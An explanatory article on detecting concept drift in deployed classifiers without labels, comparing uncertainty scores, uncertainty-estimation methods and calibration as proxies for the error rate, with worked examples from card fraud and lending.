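# Using predictive uncertainty in place of the error rate to detect concept drift in deployed classifiers

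## What is concept drift, and why can the error rate often not be watched directly?

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model works on, including changes in how the inputs relate to the right answers. A deployed classifier sorts new inputs into classes using patterns learned from its training data, and it may make more mistakes when those patterns no longer hold. The obvious safeguard is to watch the error rate, the share of predictions over a stated period that differ from the true class. But computing an error rate requires the true class of each input, its label, and in many applications labels arrive weeks late or never. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that a monitor can compute at the moment of prediction, such as the classifier's uncertainty about its own predictions.

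### Late labels in card fraud

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a fraud system modeled on the one their industrial partner runs. Payments arrive in time order, forming a data stream. Fixed rules block the plainly fraudulent ones, and a classifier estimates the probability that each remaining payment is fraudulent. Investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards and record whether the payments were fraudulent, which gives the system a few new labels every day. Some cardholders later dispute a payment they find on their statement. The system labels all other payments genuine once enough days have passed without a dispute. For the vast majority of payments, the label comes "after several days (e.g., one month)".

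Label delay is the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, labels that arrive late, and labels that never arrive, which it calls an infinite delay. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2022) measured part of the label delay in a working system. Investigators blocked 1 percent of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day, but took between a week and ten days to block a large majority. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives longer ranges, as general figures rather than measurements: 30 to 180 days for fraud, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender has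 to wait for the loan to mature.

The labels that arrive early are also an unrepresentative sample. In fraud detection, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), fraudulent payments are labelled quickly, while most genuine ones are labelled only after a fixed period. Investigators' labels are skewed too, because the classifier chose the cards they check. The problem is worse in lending, where a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it granted the loan, as Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. An error rate computed from the available labels can therefore be far from the error rate of the whole stream, and it can change because the sample changed.

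### Real, virtual and harmful drift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input X and label Y. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines concept drift between two times as any difference between the joint distributions at those times. The joint distribution equals P(X) × P(Y|X), and either factor can change. P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given input.

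Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs also change. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax reform, after which a taxpayer whose figures are the same as last year's may no longer be compliant. In card fraud, real drift occurs when criminals find a new method and a kind of payment that used to be harmless becomes fraudulent.

Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a business that predicts its customers' behavior from socio-economic data experiences virtual drift when the make-up of its customer base shifts. This can change the classifier's error rate even though every rule it learned still holds, because the error rate is an average over inputs. If e(x) is the chance that the classifier gets an input of kind x wrong, the error rate is the sum of P(x) × e(x) over all kinds. Virtual drift changes the weights P(x) but not a fixed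 classifier's e(x). Suppose the classifier errs on 2 percent of older customers, for whom it had plenty of training data, and on 20 percent of younger ones. If the share of younger customers rises from 10 to 40 percent, the error rate rises from 3.8 to 9.2 percent.

Webb and colleagues produced this effect with 100 generated streams in which each input had five attributes with three possible values each. Each of the 243 possible combinations had one fixed class, so a perfect classifier would make no errors. After 100,000 inputs, they changed how often the combinations occurred but not their classes. The error jumped substantially for most of the tree-based learners they tried, and larger changes produced larger jumps. The trees had never properly learned the rare combinations, some of which had now become common. All the learners kept receiving labels after the change. Most of the tree-based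 ones used them to recover, which a deployed classifier without labels could not do, but several other learners did not return to the error rate they would have had without the drift.

Real drift does not always harm a classifier. Webb and colleagues also describe a manufacturer of two equally common products, each defective 10 percent of the time, who improves one of them and halves its defect rate. This is real drift because P(Y|X) has changed, but the error rate of a classifier that labels every item as not defective falls from 10 percent to 7.5 percent.

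Knowing whether drift is real or virtual is therefore not enough to decide whether anyone needs to act. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* that only a loss of performance calls for action, and that an improvement should not trigger an alarm. In this sense, drift of either kind is harmful if it raises the classifier's error rate beyond a stated tolerance.

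### Conflicting names

Authors use "concept drift" in different senses, sometimes within one work. The abstract of the standard survey, *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, describes it as a change in the relation between the inputs and the target, which is real drift. Webb and colleagues credit the same survey with the broad definition, a change in the joint distribution. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), another review, also uses the broad definition and lists "dataset shift" and "concept shift" as other names for it. The paper on the drift-detection library *Frouros* (2022) reserves "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and calls a change in P(X) "data drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists "concept drift" and "data drift" as alternatives to "real drift" and "virtual drift".

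"Label shift" is the easiest of these terms to misread. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, list it among the names for a change in P(Y), the proportions of the classes. Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, use it for a change in P(Y|X) while the inputs stay the same, which they say their method cannot detect. A reader who assumes the first meaning will misjudge the method's limits, so it is safer to rely on the formula than the name.

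### What a drift detector does, and how researchers judge it

A drift detector is an algorithm that reads a sequence of numbers and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. To test one, researchers need to know when the drift in a stream began. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffle a real dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduce a change at a random point. An alarm counts as a detection if it occurs within a fixed window around the change, and as a false alarm otherwise. If the window closes without an alarm, the detector has missed the drift. The detection delay is the number of inputs between the start of the drift and the alarm.

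*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower alarm threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. Iovine and colleagues tested detectors on a synthetic stream with gradual drifts, using the errors of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model. The detector ADWIN took 518 inputs on average to detect a drift, missed 40 percent of the drifts and raised a false alarm about every 9,700 inputs. DDM, an older detector, took about 2,700 inputs and missed 70 percent, but raised a false alarm only about every 238,000 inputs. A detector's performance also depends heavily on the classifier whose errors it monitors. When Iovine and colleagues replaced naive Bayes with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data come in, DDM raised a false alarm about every 1,400 inputs, far more often than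 ADWIN did.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on its purpose. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* defines a false alarm as one raised when no drift is present, so an alarm about a harmless change in the inputs counts as correct, even though it is false for someone who only wants to know about harmful drift. The model's accuracy after retraining is not a substitute for these measures. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that detectors that fire often tend to lead to higher accuracy, up to a point, apparently because each alarm, right or wrong, causes the model to be retrained on newer data.

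### Three families of detector

Error-based detectors, such as the Drift Detection Method (DDM), monitor the classifier's mistakes. After i predictions, DDM computes the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1−p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. Suppose p + s is lowest after 1,000 predictions, when the classifier has erred on 5 percent of them. Then s is about 0.7 percentage points, and the drift threshold is just under 7.1 percent. DDM will declare drift by the 2,000th prediction only if the classifier errs on slightly more than 8 percent of the second thousand. The Page-Hinkley test adds up deviations over time and compares the total with a threshold, while ADWIN compares the average of the older inputs in a window with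 the average of the newer ones.

All of these detectors, when they monitor errors, need a label for every prediction they count. They can use late labels, but then the alarm is late too. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied drift in a stream of more than 54 million payments from ten months, so a one-month label delay there adds over five million payments to the detection delay. Even with prompt labels, an error-based alarm can mislead. Prati and de Faria point out that when a classifier errs more on one class than on another, the error rate changes with the class proportions, even if the classifier recognizes each class as well as before.

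Input-based detectors need no labels because they compare recent inputs with older ones. For example, they may apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two samples are, to each feature. Their weakness is that they take no account of the model. Baier and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature to which a neural network assigned a weight of zero in training. If that feature changes, an input-based detector raises an alarm and the operator pays for new labels, even though the predictions are unaffected. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none mattered in operation.

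Output-based detectors monitor a model's predicted classes, its probabilities or some number derived from them. For example, in *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a second model to imitate the first and monitor how often it fails to do so. A change in a feature the model ignores does not affect the model's output. But like input-based detectors, output-based detectors miss a change in P(Y|X) if the inputs do not change, because the outputs then stay the same too.

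### The proposal to monitor uncertainty

Baier and colleagues propose an output-based detector that uses uncertainty in place of the error. For each input, a neural network gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, and ADWIN monitors that measure for changes. They argue that this can work because earlier studies found that uncertainty correlates with the error on test data. The operator obtains no labels until ADWIN raises an alarm. Experts then label the most recent inputs (in the experiments, a batch equal to 1 percent of the stream), and the operator retrains the network on these and the original training data. This requires somebody who can supply labels on request, which is plausible in the case Baier and colleagues have in mind, a production line where human inspectors used to judge every part, but less so in card fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect fraud investigators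 to ignore requests to check payments that may well be genuine, because each check takes time away from a riskier card.

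## How is a classifier's uncertainty measured without labels?

Most classifiers output a probability for every class and predict the class with the highest probability. A monitor can use these probabilities to compute a single uncertainty score for each input without knowing the label. The operator has to choose a formula for the score and a method for obtaining the probabilities.

### Confidence, margin and entropy

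A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. One minus confidence is therefore the classifier's own estimate of the chance that its prediction is wrong. This estimate is 0 when one class has all the probability, and at most 1 − 1/K when there are K classes.

The margin is the highest class probability minus the second highest. A small margin means an uncertain prediction, so a monitor designed for a number that rises with the error rate should use one minus the margin.

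Shannon entropy measures how spread out all the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The sum runs over the classes, and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all K classes are equally likely, at log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 2.6 bits for six.

| Prediction | 1 − confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.286 bits |
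| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.881 bits |

With two classes, the three scores always rank inputs in the same order, but they are on different scales. Between the two predictions in the table, one minus confidence grows sixfold and entropy only about threefold. This difference can affect a detector that compares average scores.

With three or more classes, confidence, margin and entropy can even rank predictions differently. The predictions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence. The first is more uncertain by margin (0.01 against 0.25) because two classes are almost tied, but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.50 bits against 1.07) because all three classes remain plausible.

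Entropy, confidence and margin all measure a classifier's uncertainty without true labels. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) used entropy throughout *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, on the mistaken grounds that it is the only such measure for classification.

### A single softmax pass

The last layer of a neural network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

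p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2.94 gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and a difference of 0.85 gives 0.70 and 0.30. The classifier already computes the logits to make its prediction, so the uncertainty score takes almost no extra computation.

However, a network can assign a high probability to a class without good grounds. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class problem in which the network gives one class a probability of 1 at a point far outside the range of its training data. Many other functions would fit the training data equally well but give different predictions at that point.

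Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and SWAG address this problem by averaging the predictions of several networks, or of several versions of one network. Where the predictions differ, the averaged probabilities are less extreme. The monitor then computes the entropy or another score from the average.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a new random selection of a network's units to zero for each input, to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Operators normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. The same input passes through the network many times, each time with different units set to zero, and the monitor averages the resulting probabilities.

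Gal and Ghahramani justify this with a proof that a network with dropout before every layer of weights approximates a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes a distribution of functions rather than a single function. The method is appealing in practice because it works on any network already trained with dropout, without changing the network.

Monte Carlo dropout requires one pass through the network per sample, and Winter and colleagues used 100 passes for each prediction. The passes are independent, so a machine with enough spare capacity can run them all in the time of one, but the total computation is still a hundred times as large. Baier and colleagues also used Monte Carlo dropout to obtain their uncertainty values.

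### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the training data in a different order. Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy before *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using them to estimate uncertainty.

An ensemble of M networks needs M passes per prediction, far fewer than Monte Carlo dropout usually takes. Five networks can be enough, and Winter and colleagues used three. The main drawback is training time. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, reports about 3 hours to train a single model on ImageNet, a large image collection, and about 25 hours for ensemble-based models. An operator who retrains after every alarm has to train the whole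 ensemble again each time.

### SWAG

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) describes SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian), which obtains many networks from one training run. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, which usually shrink so that the weights settle. SWAG instead keeps the steps fairly large late in training, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions, and records the weights at intervals. In one set of experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the weights once per epoch after epoch 160.

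The method then fits a Gaussian, or normal distribution, to the recorded weights. Suppose one weight had the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Its mean is 1.0 and its variance is 0.02, so its standard deviation is about 0.14. A new network could take a random value from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and do the same for every other weight. Because weights also move together, SWAG stores the last K deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D and draws complete networks with the formula

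θ = θ_mean + (1/√2) · s · z₁ + (1/√(2(K−1))) · D z₂

Here s holds the standard deviation of each weight, z₁ is a list of random normal numbers, one per weight, and z₂ is a list of K such numbers. The first random term varies each weight independently, and the second moves the weights together in combinations seen during training.

Maddox and colleagues averaged the predictions of 30 networks drawn this way, so each prediction required 30 passes. The method also needs substantial storage, because it keeps K + 2 lists of numbers, each as long as the list of the model's weights. Networks that use batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using statistics of the training data, need those statistics recomputed for every network drawn. On ImageNet this meant running a tenth of the training data through each one, so it makes sense to draw the networks once and reuse them for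 all inputs.

SWAG requires training only one network. On one image dataset, Maddox and colleagues found its probabilities about as good as those of five separately trained networks, judged by the probability assigned to the true classes. They expect SWAG to underestimate how much the weights vary in most directions, because training explores only a small part of the space of possible weights.

### Activation shaping

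Activation shaping (ASH) goes back to a single pass and alters the network's internal values along the way. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed it to recognize inputs unlike the training data. At a late layer, ASH sets all values below a chosen percentile to zero. It then treats the surviving values in one of three ways:

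- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B replaces them all with one positive constant.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the values before the pruning and s₂ the sum after it.

For example, if the values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 and 2.0 and ASH removes the lowest 60 percent, only 1.4 and 2.0 remain. ASH-P passes them on unchanged, while ASH-S multiplies them by exp(4.0/3.4), or about 3.2. The rest of the network then computes its logits as usual. The method needs no retraining and no statistics from the training data.

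Performance depends heavily on the ASH variant. Djurisic and colleagues tested how well each one separates familiar from unfamiliar images, using a measure on which guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. On average, an unaltered network trained on ImageNet scored 86.2, while the same network scored 89.0 with ASH-P and 95.1 with either ASH-B or ASH-S. The variant Winter and colleagues tried on data streams was ASH-P, which Djurisic and colleagues had included mainly as a baseline for the other two.

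Winter and colleagues also replaced the energy score, which Djurisic and colleagues use by default, with entropy. The energy score, −log Σ exp(z_k), depends on the overall size of the logits as well as on their differences. The logits (10, 7) and (3, 0) give the same softmax probabilities and hence the same entropy, but their energy scores are about −10.0 and −3.0. A poor result for ASH-P with entropy would therefore be little evidence about how well ASH works as Djurisic and colleagues recommend using it.

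### What each method costs

Winter and colleagues measured the total run time of all five methods on seven streams, including training and any retraining after alarms.

| Method | Passes per prediction | Extra training or storage | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax pass | 1 | None | 6,821 s |
| ASH-P | 1 | None | 6,890 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | None if the network already uses dropout | 7,339 s |
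| SWAG | 100 | 27 lists as long as the list of weights | 9,036 s |
| Ensemble | 3 | Three networks to train and store | 15,653 s |

The hundred passes of Monte Carlo dropout added only 8 percent to the total running time, probably because the networks were small and training took most of the time. The passes would add far more with a large network and a high-volume data stream. The ensemble was slowest because its members trained and ran one after another. The methods also triggered different numbers of retrainings, so their running times are only roughly comparable.

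### Noise in the labels and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, so even a perfect model could not predict the outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it.

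Methods that produce several predictions for one input allow a monitor to estimate the two parts separately. Let p₁, …, p_M be the predictions of M ensemble members (or dropout passes, or SWAG networks) and p̄ their average. Hofman and colleagues use the standard split:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, estimates the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, the average number of bits one would learn about the label by finding out which member is right. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

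Suppose an ensemble has two members, and both predict (0.50, 0.50) for one input. Their average prediction is also (0.50, 0.50), and its entropy, the total uncertainty, is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. For another input, one member predicts (0.95, 0.05) and the other (0.05, 0.95). The average is again (0.50, 0.50), so the total is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is only 0.286 bits, so the epistemic part is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. Both members are confident but they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the prediction for this input. A monitor that tracks only the entropy of the average, like the one Winter and colleagues used, cannot distinguish the two inputs. A single softmax pass yields only one prediction, so it cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

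One minus confidence can be split in a similar way, but its epistemic part is zero whenever all members favor the same class. If one member predicts (0.95, 0.05) and the other (0.55, 0.45), the entropy formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.17 bits and the confidence formula gives zero. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used epistemic uncertainty to pick out photographs of house numbers. With Monte Carlo dropout, the entropy formula scored 89.8 and the confidence formula 63.3, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The choice of formula hardly mattered when they instead used total uncertainty to rank familiar inputs by how likely the classifier was to be wrong.

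The split is an estimate that depends on the ensemble members differing enough to disagree where data are scarce. Other researchers have criticized the mutual-information formula for lacking properties that a sound measure should have.

### Which part should respond to which drift

Epistemic uncertainty should rise when virtual drift brings in inputs unlike the training data. In the earlier example of a business whose customers become younger, the classifier was trained on few young customers, so ensemble members would probably disagree about them. If the drift instead brings more inputs that are familiar but inherently hard to predict, aleatoric uncertainty should rise and epistemic uncertainty should not. Either kind of drift can raise the error rate, so a monitor that tracks only epistemic uncertainty would miss some harmful drift.

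Neither part can respond to real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, unless the classifier goes on learning from new labels.

Hofman and colleagues tested an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that learns as data arrive, on an artificial stream of loan applications. To produce virtual drift, they replaced applicants aged 40 or over who earned at least $75,000 with younger applicants who earned less. After an abrupt switch, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and fell again, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed higher. After a gradual switch, epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. They also changed the rule for approving loans without changing the inputs. After one such change, the forest never fully learned the new rule and its uncertainty rose substantially. After another, it learned a simpler rule and its epistemic uncertainty fell to zero.

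However, the forest received the true label after every prediction. Without labels, it could not have learned about the younger applicants, so its epistemic uncertainty would have stayed high. Its uncertainty also would not have responded to the change in the approval rule.

### The PU-index, an uncertainty score that needs labels

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty is a better signal of drift than the error rate. Their score, the Prediction Uncertainty Index or PU-index, is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true class:

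u = 1 − p_y, where y is the true label

The PU-index is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class, whereas one minus confidence uses the predicted class. For the prediction (0.95, 0.05), one minus confidence is always 0.05, but the PU-index is 0.05 if the label turns out to be the first class and 0.95 if it turns out to be the second. The PU-index therefore can't be computed before the label arrives, although Hofman and colleagues cite the work as an example of uncertainty serving as a label-free proxy.

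Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about histograms of the PU-index in two windows of a stream. Each histogram has one bin for all correctly classified inputs and further bins that divide up the misclassified ones. (The published wording of the first theorem puts the misclassified inputs in the first bin, but its proof puts the correct ones there.)

The first theorem is that if the two histograms are identical, the error rates are equal, so if the error rate changes, the histogram must change as well. The proof is that the share of inputs in the first bin is the share of correct predictions, which makes the error rate one minus that share.

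The second theorem is that equal error rates do not guarantee identical histograms. The proof uses a two-class example. In one window, half the inputs have a PU-index of at most 0.1 and half have one above 0.9. In the other window, half have a PU-index between 0.1 and 0.2 and half have one between 0.8 and 0.9. The error rate is 50 percent in both windows, but the histograms differ.

The first theorem does not hold for a score computed without labels. Suppose every prediction in two windows is (0.95, 0.05), and the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time in the first window and 50 percent of the time in the second. The histograms of one minus confidence are identical, although the error rate is ten times higher in the second window. The PU-index detects the change only because it uses the labels to identify which predictions were wrong.

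The second theorem does hold for one minus confidence. In the example from its proof, that score is at most 0.1 throughout one window and between 0.1 and 0.2 throughout the other. A label-free score can therefore change while the error rate stays the same, which is a false alarm for an operator interested only in harmful drift. Without labels, the score keeps this extra sensitivity but is no longer guaranteed to reflect every change in the error rate.

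Lu and colleagues' detector, PUDD, also relies on labels. It receives the stream in chunks and tries every possible split of the data since the last alarm into an older and a newer part. For each split, it groups the correctly classified inputs into bins by their PU-index and puts all misclassified inputs into one more bin. Pearson's chi-square test then compares the counts in each bin with those expected if both parts came from the same distribution. If the smallest p-value falls below a threshold, PUDD raises an alarm.

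Suppose each part contains 1,000 inputs, 100 of them misclassified. In the older part, 600 of the correct predictions have a low PU-index and 300 a higher one. In the newer part, 450 have a low PU-index and 450 a higher one. The expected counts are 525 and 375, the chi-square statistic is about 51, and the p-value is far below 0.00001, the strictest threshold that Lu and colleagues used. PUDD would raise an alarm even though the error rate is 10 percent in both parts. PUDD applies the threshold to each division separately and does not correct for trying many of them, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the stream is higher than the threshold.

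Lu and colleagues compared PUDD with seven established detectors, including ADWIN and DDM, which monitored the error rate. They ranked the detectors by the accuracy of a classifier that adapted after each alarm. PUDD came first in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier when the classifier learned from every chunk, and in 15 of 24 when it trained only at the start and after alarms. However, they ran PUDD with three different thresholds in each comparison, which gave it three chances to come first, and ranking by accuracy tends to favor detectors that fire often. Even taken at face value, the results only compare two ways of using labels, and suggest that once labels are available, the probability given to the true class is more informative than a record of right and wrong predictions.

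## Why should uncertainty follow the error rate?

One minus a classifier's confidence in a prediction is its estimate of the chance that the prediction is wrong. The average over many predictions therefore estimates the error rate if the classifier's confidence is calibrated on the data now arriving. An operator without labels for that data can check calibration only on older data, so the case for using uncertainty in place of the error rate depends on whether the classifier stays calibrated when the data drifts.

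### From calibration to the error rate

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the actual share of correct predictions at every level:

P(correct | confidence = s) = s, for every s

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70 percent of the predictions with a confidence of 0.70 should be correct. Calibration is defined for a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so a classifier can be calibrated on last year's data but not on this year's.

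Let P(s) be the share of predictions with confidence s. A calibrated classifier gets a fraction 1 − s of them wrong, so

error rate = Σ P(s) × P(wrong | s) = Σ P(s) × (1 − s) = mean of (1 − confidence)

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the same identity in terms of accuracy, which equals mean confidence. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mean confidence of n predictions is an unbiased estimate of accuracy with a variance of at most 1/(4n), so with 500 predictions its standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

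Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from perfect calibration. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, describe the usual calculation. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions n_m in each bin:

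ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.91, and the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.72. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.032. The overall mean confidence is 0.850 and the overall accuracy is 0.834, so the proxy differs from the error rate by 0.016. This is smaller than the ECE because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the proxy, while the ECE adds their sizes. The proxy therefore never differs from the error rate by more than the ECE on the same data.

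Neural networks are often overconfident, and operators can correct this after training. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, which the operator chooses using labelled data held back from training. With T = 2, a logit difference of 2.94 shrinks to 1.47, which lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.81 but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Isotonic regression also needs labelled data but is more flexible, because it fits a rising step function that converts raw confidence into observed accuracy.

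### Easy and hard inputs

Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on easy inputs and errs on 5 percent of them, and has a confidence of 0.70 on hard inputs and errs on 30 percent of them. At first, 80 percent of the inputs in the stream are easy. The error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, and the mean of one minus confidence is also 0.10. Virtual drift then changes the mix to 50/50, and both numbers rise to 0.175.

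| Situation | Error rate | Mean of 1 − confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mix | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50/50 mix | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 50/50 mix, confidence 0.90 on every input | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| 50/50 mix, error on hard inputs up to 45 percent | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The third row describes a classifier that makes the same errors but has a confidence of 0.90 on every input. It is right 90 percent of the time on the 80/20 mix, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But because its confidence is the same on easy and hard inputs, the proxy stays at 0.10 when the mix changes.

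In the last row, the original classifier also undergoes real drift, which raises its error on hard inputs to 45 percent while its confidence on them stays at 0.70. Of the total 15-point rise in the error rate, the proxy captures the 7.5 points that come from the new mix but misses the 7.5 from the new relation between inputs and labels.

When calibration holds, the proxy is less noisy than the error rate. A prediction with a 30 percent chance of being wrong adds either 0 or 1 to the error count, but always adds 0.30 to the proxy's total. In windows of 500 inputs from the 80/20 mix, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.45 for the proxy.

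### When calibration carries over to new data

The original classifier is calibrated within each group of inputs, whereas the one with constant confidence is calibrated only on average. After a drift, accuracy at confidence s is the average of the groups' accuracies at that confidence, weighted by each group's new share of those predictions. If every group's accuracy is s, the average is s whatever the weights. The constant classifier's accuracy at confidence 0.90 is 95 percent on easy inputs and 70 percent on hard ones, so its calibration depends on the mix of easy and hard inputs.

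Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition for calibration to survive virtual drift. Let S be the classifier's predicted probabilities. The relation between S and the labels is the same before and after the drift if and only if, for every output s,

E_old[P(Y|X) | S = s] = E_new[P(Y|X) | S = s]

Each side is the average true class probability over the inputs that produce the output s. When only the confidence needs to be calibrated, S is the confidence, and each side is the average true probability that the prediction is correct.

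This expectation consistency condition is weaker than requiring the inputs to stay the same. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an input x follows a normal distribution centered on −0.5 before the drift and on 0.5 after it. The classifier gives the first class a probability of 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the classifier's output is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5, so it doesn't matter that x = 1 is now the more common of the two. The condition preserves whatever relation existed between the predicted and true probabilities, so this classifier is as miscalibrated on the new data as it was on the old.

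Without labels, an operator cannot verify the condition, because it contains P(Y|X). Dong and colleagues estimate P(Y|X) with an extra output layer trained on old labels, then train the classifier to bring the two averages together. In one experiment, they trained a small network on two collections of handwritten digits and applied it to photographs of house numbers, where its ECE was 61.9 percent. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 61.3 percent, while their method reduced it to 21.5 percent. Calibration with labels from the new data reduced it to about 1 percent.

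*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that calibration on old data tends to leave accuracy estimates too optimistic, because accuracy is usually lower on the new data. Gong and colleagues instead cluster labelled images from several settings by their features, fit a calibration temperature for each cluster, and give each new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. On a collection of everyday-object images, this lowered the ECE by 8.86 percentage points compared with earlier methods. The method can only help if some of the labelled settings resemble the new one.

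An experiment by Kivimäki and colleagues closely matches the example of constant confidence. They generated easy and hard inputs, trained seven kinds of classifier on an 80/20 mix, calibrated them with isotonic regression, and then raised the share of hard inputs. In one scenario, the labels depended on an input's distance from a circle. Logistic regression separates classes with a straight line, so it could not learn this pattern, but its calibration error on the 80/20 mix was still only 0.1 percent. On a 50/50 mix, its accuracy fell from 80.1 to 59.4 percent, and the accuracy estimated from mean confidence was off by 19.8 points, nearly the whole drop. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, could learn the circle. Its accuracy fell from 92.0 to 88.4 percent, and the estimate was off by only 1.1 points, about as much as chance would produce in windows of 500 inputs.

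### Entropy is not an error rate

The identity applies to one minus confidence but not to entropy. In the easy/hard example, each easy input has an entropy of 0.286 bits and each hard input 0.881 bits. When the mix changes from 80/20 to 50/50, mean entropy rises from 0.405 to 0.584 bits. The rise correctly signals a change, but 0.584 bits does not mean an error rate of 58 percent. Entropy also does not rise in proportion to errors, since it increases by 44 percent while errors increase by 75 percent.

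Mean entropy can also change while the error rate stays the same. If a calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on every input, its error rate is 10 percent, the same as on the 80/20 mix, but its mean entropy is 0.469 bits instead of 0.405. A detector that monitors entropy could therefore raise a false alarm even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

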